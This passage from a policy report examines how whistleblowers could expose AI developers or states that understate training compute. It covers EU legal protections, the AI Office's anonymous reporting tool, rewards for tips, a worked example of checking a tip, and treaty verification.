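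The Directive treats disclosures of trade secrets in the same way. A training engineer could lawfully give the AI Office job logs that prove the true total. Giving similar logs to California's Attorney General would be riskier. The European protection covers only what is necessary to reveal a false figure, which may include twenty relevant job records but almost certainly not the whole training codebase. The Directive also gives no immunity for obtaining information through a separate crime, such as breaking into a computer system.

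A successful whistleblower can get full compensation for their losses, under rules that each country sets. According to Koivula and Koch, remedies include reinstatement and back pay, and some countries add further damages. The Directive lists loss of income and other financial loss as forms of retaliation. This should help an engineer who claims for lost shares, although national courts may disagree about how to value unvested shares.

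### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office opened its whistleblower tool in November 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page invites reports from anyone professionally connected to a provider of general-purpose models. They can write in any EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous. A secure inbox lets the AI Office ask follow-up questions without learning who is answering. If a report concerns training compute, the AI Office can ask which jobs the company left out or which number format the chips used, and the answers could turn a vague suspicion into a usable tip.

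The tool is the only anonymous route to the AI Office. PPC Land, a trade news site, compared it with two channels that require complainants to give their names, one for the public and one for companies that build products on other providers' models. The public channel also excludes complaints about model providers' duties under Articles 53 to 55, which include the compute documentation.

Pingen reports that the AI Office confirms receipt of a report within seven working days and says within 14 whether it can handle the case. It promises feedback within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances. An engineer who reports an undeclared training run in its first week might therefore not hear what the AI Office has done until the run is over.

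Three staff members receive all reports sent through the EU AI Office's whistleblowing tool, according to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, praises the tool's confidentiality rules, but it is not fully independent because it advised the AI Office on its policies. It also acknowledges that it cannot verify how the rules work in practice.

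The AI Office may also have few people to follow up a complicated tip. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A team of that size could more easily handle a well-documented report about three omitted training jobs than a request to audit a developer's whole cluster.

The Commission does not appear to have published how many reports the tool has received or whether any led to action. Member states must send the Commission yearly statistics, where available, on reports to their own authorities, but that duty does not cover the AI Office. The publicly known enforcement could have started without a tip. Mätzler describes the August 2026 requests for information as going to providers generally, with extra questions for those with systemic-risk models. In November, the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic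 about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

### What the developer can see during a fine case

Keeping a whistleblower's identity secret becomes harder if the European Commission tries to fine the developer, because the developer has a right to examine the evidence. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), once the developer has received the Commission's preliminary findings, it can see the documents they mention, with confidential information removed. A small number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the whole file unredacted, but they must not pass it on to the developer.

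The Commission can withhold or redact a document from these outside advisers only in exceptional circumstances, when disclosure would harm the person who supplied it more than it would help the defence. The regulation presumes that people who volunteer documents for the proceedings agree to this access. It has no specific exception for whistleblowers. Its exclusion for the Commission's own correspondence and confidential information might cover messages in the tool's inbox, but the wording is ambiguous.

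AIWI reports that the AI Office has promised to get a whistleblower's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties. It is unclear how this promise fits with the advisers' right to read the whole file. Removing a name may also do little to hide the whistleblower's identity if the report quotes a calculation that only a few people have seen. An insider would be wise to ask the AI Office about this through the inbox before attaching any documents.

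The same regulation is more helpful on late reports. The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine, counted from the infringement, or from its end if it continues. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts the period, up to a usual maximum of ten years. An engineer who reveals two years after the training run that the reported figure was false is therefore still in time, provided the evidence has survived.

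### Gaps within the EU

The Directive requires each government to write its standards into national law, so a whistleblower in Dublin, for example, sues under Irish law. Koivula and Koch report that all 27 member states had adopted such laws by July 2025, but that a 2024 Commission review had found shortcomings in several of them, including in the breaches they covered and their protection against retaliation. Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, had not yet designated a regulator to receive reports about AI.

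Some countries may also have been slow to add the AI Act to their whistleblower laws. In those countries, an employer could argue that its employee has no claim, because EU courts do not normally let people enforce a directive directly against a private company. The employee could reply that Article 87 is part of a regulation, which applies without national legislation. The employee could also use AIWI's argument that the Directive covered the AI Act from the start because the Act is a product safety law. The protection has existed for only four months, so courts have had little time to settle the point.

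Models on the market before August 2025 create a different difficulty, because their providers generally have until August 2027 to comply. If an engineer reports today that the documentation for a model from early 2025 understates its compute, the provider can argue that it did not yet have to prepare that documentation. The engineer might still have reasonable grounds to expect a breach in 2027. The engineer's case would be stronger if the provider had already given the AI Office the false figure in reply to a request, since a misleading answer is itself an offence. The problem will shrink as developers replace older models.

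The AI Office pays no rewards, but the Directive requires member states to provide free, independent advice and, in some cases, legal aid. Member states may also offer financial and psychological support. According to Koivula and Koch, a public institute in Belgium helps whistleblowers with legal costs and provides psychological and media support. Such help may reassure a junior employee who could not afford a lawyer, but it will do less for a senior engineer who stands to lose shares worth several years' pay.

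### Staff outside the EU

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco works for an American developer under a Californian contract. The job logs show that training a model took 5 × 10^25 operations. A colleague in the Brussels office mentions that the company declared 2 × 10^25. The engineer reports both numbers through the AI Office's tool, and the developer finds out and dismisses the engineer for sharing confidential information.

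The AI Office can accept the report and investigate it. AIWI confirms that people outside the EU may use the tool, but warns that an employee in California would get no European protection against retaliation. That protection depends on where someone works and which law governs their contract, not on their citizenship. The table applies Koivula and Koch's reading to four employees of the same developer.

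| Place of work | Law governing the contract | Protection under the Directive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paris | French | Yes |
| Paris | Californian | Yes, though the developer may dispute it |
| San Francisco | Irish | Yes, but harder to enforce |
| San Francisco | Californian | No |

A European court would probably refuse to hear the San Francisco engineer's case. EU rules generally let employees sue where their employer is established or where they usually work, and for this engineer both places are in the United States. A subsidiary in Dublin or Brussels would probably not change that if it had nothing to do with the engineer's job.

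A Californian court would hear the case but apply American law, which probably gives no protection to someone who reports a breach of the AI Act to EU regulators. The developer might also sue the engineer over the job logs. The engineer could lose their job with no remedy even if the report was accurate and led to a fine. A colleague in Paris who sent the same report would have a strong claim.

Apart from staying anonymous, the engineer can reduce the risk by looking for an American violation in the same facts. If the developer also misled its investors, a report to the Securities and Exchange Commission may bring protection, but the engineer would need to make it before the developer retaliated. AIWI describes this protection as possible but dependent on a separate procedure. If the developer also broke SB 53, the engineer could report that in California.

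The colleague in Brussels could also make the report, since they learned both the declared and the true figure through their work and would have protection under Belgian law. Colleagues may often be able to divide the work this way, because European legal and policy staff are likely to help prepare filings for the Commission and so know the declared figure, while their American colleagues know the true one. The engineer would still be at risk if the developer worked out where the true figure came from.

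An engineer could also go to the developer's authorised representative. Article 54 of the AI Act generally requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU, which must check that the technical documentation exists and that the provider has met its obligations. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, it must give up the role and immediately tell the AI Office why. Credible evidence from an engineer could therefore oblige the representative to alert the AI Office. But the representative works for the developer and might just ask it for an explanation, and nothing in the AI Act protects an American engineer who sends the representative job logs.

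### Promises in the Code of Practice

Some developers have signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary set of measures that can help providers show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which is for models with systemic risk, commits signatories to promoting a healthy risk culture, regardless of where their staff work. The chapter's examples of such a culture include telling staff about the company's whistleblower protection policy every year and making that policy easy to find.

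Another example is not retaliating against anyone who gives the authorities information from their work about a model's systemic risks and reasonably believes it is true. The Code counts dismissal, demotion, legal action and negative evaluations as retaliation. The example covers anyone who worked for the signatory, so it appears to include the engineer in San Francisco.

The Code's protection is weak, however. It presents these practices as indicators of a healthy culture, so a signatory could argue that it meets the commitment in other ways. The practices also concern information about systemic risks. A report that a company hid a model to avoid assessing its risks fits that description well, but a company that understated the training compute of a model it had already assessed could say this was only a documentation error. Not every developer has signed the Code, and PPC Land notes that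 Meta refused to in 2025.

The AI Office can monitor whether signatories follow the Code. A company that dismissed an engineer for reporting to Brussels would find it harder to cite the Code as evidence of compliance, but this would not restore the engineer's job. If the company had repeated the promise in its own staff policy, the engineer might be able to sue for breach of contract in California, depending on the wording. The AI Office could improve the engineer's chances by asking each signatory to state in its policy that the promise covers staff outside the EU and reports about training compute.

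## Running a reporting programme: from tip to confirmed finding

A reporting programme has to let engineers learn what compute figure their company declared and help the regulator tell good tips from bad ones, because legal protection does little if either is missing. The AI Office could run a programme, as could a developer for its own staff or several governments under a treaty. Whoever runs it has to decide who sees the declared figure, where staff can report a suspicion, whether to pay them, how to check their reports, and how much confidential information to collect.

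### Letting staff see the declared figure

Publishing the figure is the simplest option and costs almost nothing. The developer should also list the stages of training that the figure covers, because an engineer can't tell from a total whether it includes their own team's work. Developers may object that a precise total and a list of stages would help their rivals.

Baker and colleagues describe a way to show staff the reported compute figure without publishing it. They designed it for states checking each other's compliance with a treaty, but a regulator could use it too. The developer loads its declarations onto an ordinary computer, and an employee reads the parts that concern their own work. A representative of the developer and one of the inspectors supervise from places where neither can see the screen or keyboard. The inspectors then know that the employee has read the declarations,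 and the developer knows that the inspectors haven't.

The inspectors take away only a cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. If the filing the regulator received gives the same code, the employee and the regulator saw the same declaration. Without this check, a developer could show its engineers the true figure and file a false one. The AI Office already has the declared figure, so it could simply show engineers its own copy if the developer agrees.

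Another option is for named engineers to sign the reported compute figure. Scher suggests signed statements from employees in several divisions, modelled on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Under that act, chief executives and chief financial officers personally certify their companies' financial reports and face criminal penalties for false statements. At least one of the engineers who sign should have access to the job logs.

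An engineer who has to sign the reported compute figure has a reason to read the calculation behind it and a clear opportunity to object. But someone who has signed a false figure shares the blame for it and may be less willing to report it later. It would therefore make sense to show the figure to everyone who worked on the training run but ask only a few of them to sign.

### Where to take a suspicion

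An internal channel is best for honest mistakes, because the company can correct the calculation before it files anything. It is much less useful if the people in charge ordered the deception, as at Volkswagen. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) cites research in which internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That doesn't prove internal reporting is more dangerous, since many people report internally first. AIWI also quotes the National Whistleblower Center's warning that company lawyers must act in the company's interest and don't have to pass complaints to the government.

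A regulator's channel, such as the AI Office's anonymous tool, bypasses the company's lawyers. But many insiders will be unsure whether what they have seen is a breach, and may not want to approach a regulator until they know. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets them put questions anonymously to independent experts without revealing confidential information. For example, an engineer could ask whether compute used to generate synthetic data that was later discarded counts towards the total, without naming the company or the model.

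In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker recommend an official body that would help people work out whether they have reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred. Many whistleblowers seemed to them highly distressed, which probably affected the whistleblowers' decisions. They also recommend that the office accept anonymous tips, through either a lawyer or an online platform, and protect its systems against hackers.

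Even on an anonymous platform, the contents of a report can identify the sender when few people know the facts. Showing the declared figure to more staff reduces that risk. If 60 people have seen the figure and 40 of them can open the job logs, a report that gives only the declared and true totals could have come from any of the 40.

### Whether to pay for tips

The nearest precedent for rewarding reports about compute is an American bill on the smuggling of AI chips. It would award 10–30% of the fine to people whose original information led to penalties of more than $1 million, according to IAPS's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, a brief from a think tank that supports the bill. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls, would run the programme. Foreigners could claim awards too, and whistleblowers could stay anonymous. The bill passed the Senate unanimously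 in May 2026 and then went to the House, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026).

The bill's supporters point to a case in which nobody reported a violation in time. Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2.9 million AI chip dies, the pieces of silicon that hold the circuits, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The violation became known only when the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei chip and recognised TSMC's work. Lawfare notes that TSMC had shipped millions of chips by then. IAPS calculates that if TSMC were fined $1 billion, an informant could have received up to $300 million.

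Beri and Baker also favour paying whistleblowers a share of the fine. They cite a review of experiments which found that rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing, and economic theory by Givati, in which the best reward rises with the wrongdoer's gain from breaking the law and with how much the whistleblower stands to lose by reporting it. Both are high in AI, so they suggest going above 10–30% unless the fines are very large. But the reward must stay below the fine, or a company and an employee could agree to break the law, collect the reward and split the surplus.

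For compute, the main difficulty is that there may be little or no fine to share. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, so a single violation would not meet the chip bill's threshold of more than $1 million. Without the threshold, an award of 10–30% of that maximum would be $100,000–300,000, which is little compared with the stock a senior researcher might lose. In Europe, a developer with an annual turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, and 10–30% of that would be €30–90 million. But the Commission may never impose the maximum for one wrong number, and an error within its 30% margin would probably bring no fine.

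Reports of chip smuggling are easier to reward because every shipment has a price. BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of the transaction, and several of the known cases involved more than $100 million. Even so, IAPS accepts that people have little incentive to report a violator who can't pay. Beri and Baker recommend sanctions large enough to cancel out what a company expects to gain by breaking the law. For compute reporting, that would take new legislation. A regulator could also pay a fixed minimum for any confirmed report from a pool of all the fines it collects. The chip bill would create such a fund, but each award would still depend on the fine in that case.

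Critics worry that rewards encourage false claims. IAPS replies that the SEC makes whistleblowers swear that their information is true, bans people who file frivolous reports, and reviews every report before acting. Beri and Baker argue that the number of false tips matters less than how often they succeed, because a company that expects to be fined whether or not it obeys the law has less reason to obey it. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only for independently confirmed allegations. These are good answers as long as the office has enough competent staff to confirm the allegations.

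Companies also fear that employees will hide problems from them and go straight to the government for the money. The SEC tries to prevent this by rewarding people who raise concerns internally first, and it can still pay them if the company then reports itself. According to IAPS, three-quarters of whistleblowers in fiscal 2021 had tried internal channels before going to the SEC. An AI regulator could copy the SEC's rule by treating the date of an internal report as the date of the tip, so that nobody loses an award by giving the company a chance to correct its reported compute figure.

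An employee might also create a violation in order to report it. IAPS considers this highly unlikely because awards come only from penalties that the wrongdoer has paid. That is a good reason if the employee would pay the penalty, but a weaker one for compute, because an employee could leave a training stage out of the calculation, report the omission and let the employer pay. The rules should therefore deny awards to anyone who planned the false figure, but still allow them for people who helped on a manager's orders.

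Money may also weaken the moral motives that drove nearly all of the 30 whistleblowers. Beri and Baker report that the experimental evidence is mixed, but they think the benefits of rewards outweigh the drawbacks. They would consider excluding people such as auditors from rewards, because they already have strong incentives to find wrongdoing. They also warn that if a government starts with very generous rewards, companies may use the programme as an argument against audits.

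If the regulator can spend the fines on general enforcement, it may be tempted to seek unjust penalties to raise revenue. IAPS recommends restricting the money to awards and the programme's core functions.

### Sorting and checking a tip

A slow or understaffed office discourages the next whistleblower. Doubt that anyone would act on their report was a deterrent for at least 40% of the people Beri and Baker studied. They recommend generous funding and staffing, and cite criticism of the SEC for having only 30–50 people to sort through tens of thousands of tips a year. They also want the office to advertise itself through press releases and mandatory training, and to build trust with endorsements from officials and industry leaders. The SEC's programme started slowly, possibly because few people knew about it. The chip bill would give BIS 60 days to decide whether a report is credible and,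 if so, to open an investigation.

For a tip about compute, the office should begin with four questions:

- Which training run does the tip concern?
- When did the run, or the missing part of it, start and end?
- Which chips did it use, and how many?
- How does the whistleblower know?

The answers to the first three questions are enough for a rough calculation. If the total is close to the declared figure even on assumptions that favour the whistleblower's claim, the tip can wait. The fourth answer shows whether the whistleblower saw the job in the scheduling software or heard about it from someone else. The office should also ask how many other people know the same facts, so that it can avoid exposing the whistleblower when it approaches the company.

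If the tip looks credible, the office should first tell the developer to preserve its records, and then ask for job logs, invoices and power data. The request should cover more than the office needs, such as every large job over six months, so that it reveals much less about the tip. A request for one job on one date would show the developer what the tip was about and perhaps who sent it.

The developer produces its own job logs and could alter them, so the office needs to check them against other companies' records. A cloud provider can supply its own copy of an invoice, and the electricity company can supply power readings as a rougher check. Baker and colleagues point out that a company can forge financial documents too, but that doing so becomes riskier when the people who would have to forge them might report it.

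Scher suggests making companies keep records, such as compute workload logs, code changes and meeting notes, and hand over selected ones on request. Companies would probably accept this more readily than full-time on-site inspectors, but it gives weaker evidence. A regulator could make later alterations easier to detect by requiring cryptographically signed records, which Scher mentions for software code.

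### One tip with three possible endings

Suppose a developer tells the AI Office that it trained a model with 2.1 × 10^25 operations, based on a 60-day main run on 10,000 H100 chips at 40% utilisation. A cluster operator who has seen the declaration uses the anonymous tool to report that the company left out a later reinforcement learning job. The operator says the job appeared in the scheduling software and reserved the same 10,000 chips for 40 days, but doesn't know what the company did with the result.

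At 40% utilisation, the later job would have added about 1.4 × 10^25 operations and raised the total to 3.4 × 10^25. That is over 60% more than the developer declared, so the AI Office requests the records. They could show any of the following:

| | Confirmed | Within the margin | Unfounded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips the job used | 10,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Utilisation | 35% | 30% | 35% |
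| Did the job contribute to the released model? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Operations left out | 1.2 × 10^25 | 0.4 × 10^25 | None |
| Corrected total | 3.2 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Excess over the declared figure | More than 50% | Less than 20% | None |

Three sets of records confirm the finding. The cloud provider's invoice lists 24 million chip-hours, which matches 10,000 chips over 100 days, and the power readings show the cluster was busy throughout. Saved copies of the model show that the job started from the end of the main run and produced the version the company released. The AI Office can conclude that the reported compute figure is wrong, subject to the developer's reply, and can propose a fine for negligence without showing that anyone lied.

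**Within the margin.** The operator was right that the developer had left out the job but overestimated its size, because 6,000 of the 10,000 chips reserved for it sat idle. The developer should still have counted the work, so the AI Office can ask it to correct its documentation. The AI Office should also keep a record of the case, because the developer will find it harder to call the omission an oversight if it leaves out the same stage for its next model.

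**Unfounded.** The developer explains that the job was a failed experiment and that it released the model as it was before the job. If this is true, the declared figure is correct, because the European guidelines exclude failed experiments. A developer hiding a stage of training might offer the same explanation, so the AI Office can check it by comparing a hash of the released model with a hash of the copy the developer saved at the end of the main run. If they match, the job did not change the released model.

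The operator in the third case made a reasonable mistake and should keep their legal protection. The AI Office should use the tool's inbox to tell the operator why it is closing the case, because the operator may know something that contradicts the developer's explanation. The message should be general enough not to reveal the developer's secrets.

### Limiting what whistleblowers disclose

For these calculations, the AI Office needs each job's start and end times, the number and type of chips, the number format and the utilisation. It does not need the model, its training data or the company's code. A hash can show whether two copies of a model are the same without revealing either.

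Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspectors and the developer agree in advance on what employees may disclose. Employees could describe a violation and explain where to look for evidence, but they could not send models, data or code outside a system designed to keep that material confidential. The two sides could also agree on which questions inspectors may ask, so that employees could tell the company if an inspector pressed them for trade secrets.

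Such an agreement would help nervous engineers by listing exactly what they were allowed to pass on. In California, where the general whistleblower law has an exception for trade secrets, the developer could write the same list into its confidentiality agreements. A developer might negotiate a list so short that it excludes job logs, so a regulator should insist that the list include everything needed to calculate a run's compute.

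### What AI companies offer now

Few AI companies have published their whistleblowing policies. In Future of Life Institute's survey *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI pointed to a public policy, while xAI and Anthropic said they had policies but kept them private. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, preferred not to answer. By January 2026, according to AIWI, Anthropic had published a policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing AI risks, but xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published no whistleblowing policy. The Information reports that one company, which it does not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter when AIWI campaigned for companies to release their policies.

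AIWI considers OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive of those that are public. The table compares OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) with the steps above.

| Step | OpenAI's policy | What is missing for compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Show staff the figure | No provision | A right to see the figure for their own run |
| Offer a channel | Managers, the compliance team, an anonymous line and outside authorities | An independent technical adviser |
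| Pay rewards | No provision | Possibly nothing, if a regulator pays |
| Check the report | Acknowledgement within two business days, an investigation, and normally an update within 30 days | A check by someone outside the company |
| Protect trade secrets | A ban on taking documents outside the company's IT system "unless protected by law" | A list of what staff may give a regulator |

OpenAI handles reports of misconduct differently from concerns about AI safety, and the difference could decide what happens to a tip about compute. Investigators respond to reports of misconduct, which includes breaking the law, by collecting documents and interviewing people. When someone raises a safety concern, the compliance team instead checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation. If senior executives had knowingly decided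 to hide a training run, the team could conclude that the right people had made the decision. An engineer who suspects a hidden run should therefore report it as a possible breach of the law.

OpenAI's policy has improved since 2024. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised the earlier version because reports went through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. The compliance team now coordinates the process, but AIWI finds it unclear how independent that team is. AIWI also notes that the policy doesn't commit to the monthly updates that California requires, and that it has no separate procedure for reports about senior leaders and no right of appeal. OpenAI may do some of these things in practice. But an engineer who suspects an executive of ordering a false figure can't tell from the policy who would handle the report, and would do better to contact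 a regulator.

### When a state runs the secret project

Some researchers want whistleblowers to help enforce international agreements on AI. In these cases, a government might be the one hiding the training run. Scher considers 28 ways to verify a treaty restricting AI research and concludes that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective ways to find covert projects. This is an informal judgement about costs and benefits, not a test result.

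A state can suppress whistleblowers far more effectively than a company can. It can choose people for their loyalty, watch them at work and at home, and threaten their families. If 30 carefully chosen people know about a project and each has a 0.2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is only about 6%, even if they decide independently. Whistleblowing could therefore miss most such projects, though it may still be one of the best ways to find them.

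Baker and colleagues propose that employees visit a building the inspectors have secured, because encrypted messages don't protect someone who is on camera or whose computer the state has tampered with. The state would have to send relevant staff there regularly, for visits of equal length, so that a visit wouldn't single anyone out. During each visit, inspectors would ask the employee to check the declarations about their own work, or to provide information that should match those declarations.

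A state could send impostors or leave out the people who know too much. Inspectors could look for this by checking visitors' publications and testing whether they have the knowledge their jobs require. An impostor could also reveal the deception. Some suppliers are too large for every employee to visit. TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have about 100,000 employees, so inspectors would have to concentrate on the most relevant staff.

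Whistleblowers would also need protection. Scher suggests offering asylum to them and their families. Beri and Baker recommend witness protection for people who face threats of violence, and mention special US visas for foreign informants. They also want a legal ban on ordinary retaliation that the authorities enforce without waiting for a complaint. Gitau and colleagues would add fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue, but a fine would hardly deter a government running the project itself.

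Scher also proposes that world leaders publicly declare that taking part in a covert project is a serious offence, even on a superior's orders. The director of the CIA set a precedent in 1973 by ordering all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. Such a declaration might persuade a hesitant engineer, but a leader who had approved a secret project could make the same declaration.

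A more basic weakness is that the visits depend on the state's cooperation. A government that denies having a second project will not send that project's staff to meet inspectors. The visits might still help if the secret project borrowed people from known laboratories. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people worldwide have the relevant skills, so inspectors might notice if several well-known researchers stopped turning up.

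Baker and colleagues doubt that the incentives they propose would overcome a major effort to divide up the work and keep staff loyal. They consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but of unclear effectiveness, and recommend them as one of six layers of verification, alongside technical checks on the chips. The layers can support one another, because a state needs people to tamper with monitoring equipment, and any of those people could report it. Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem, especially once AI systems can do the research.

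Even a good tip about a secret site has to be confirmed. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member state demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but no country has ever demanded one. A treaty on AI would need inspections that governments were willing to demand, or intelligence agencies that could confirm tips from outside the site.
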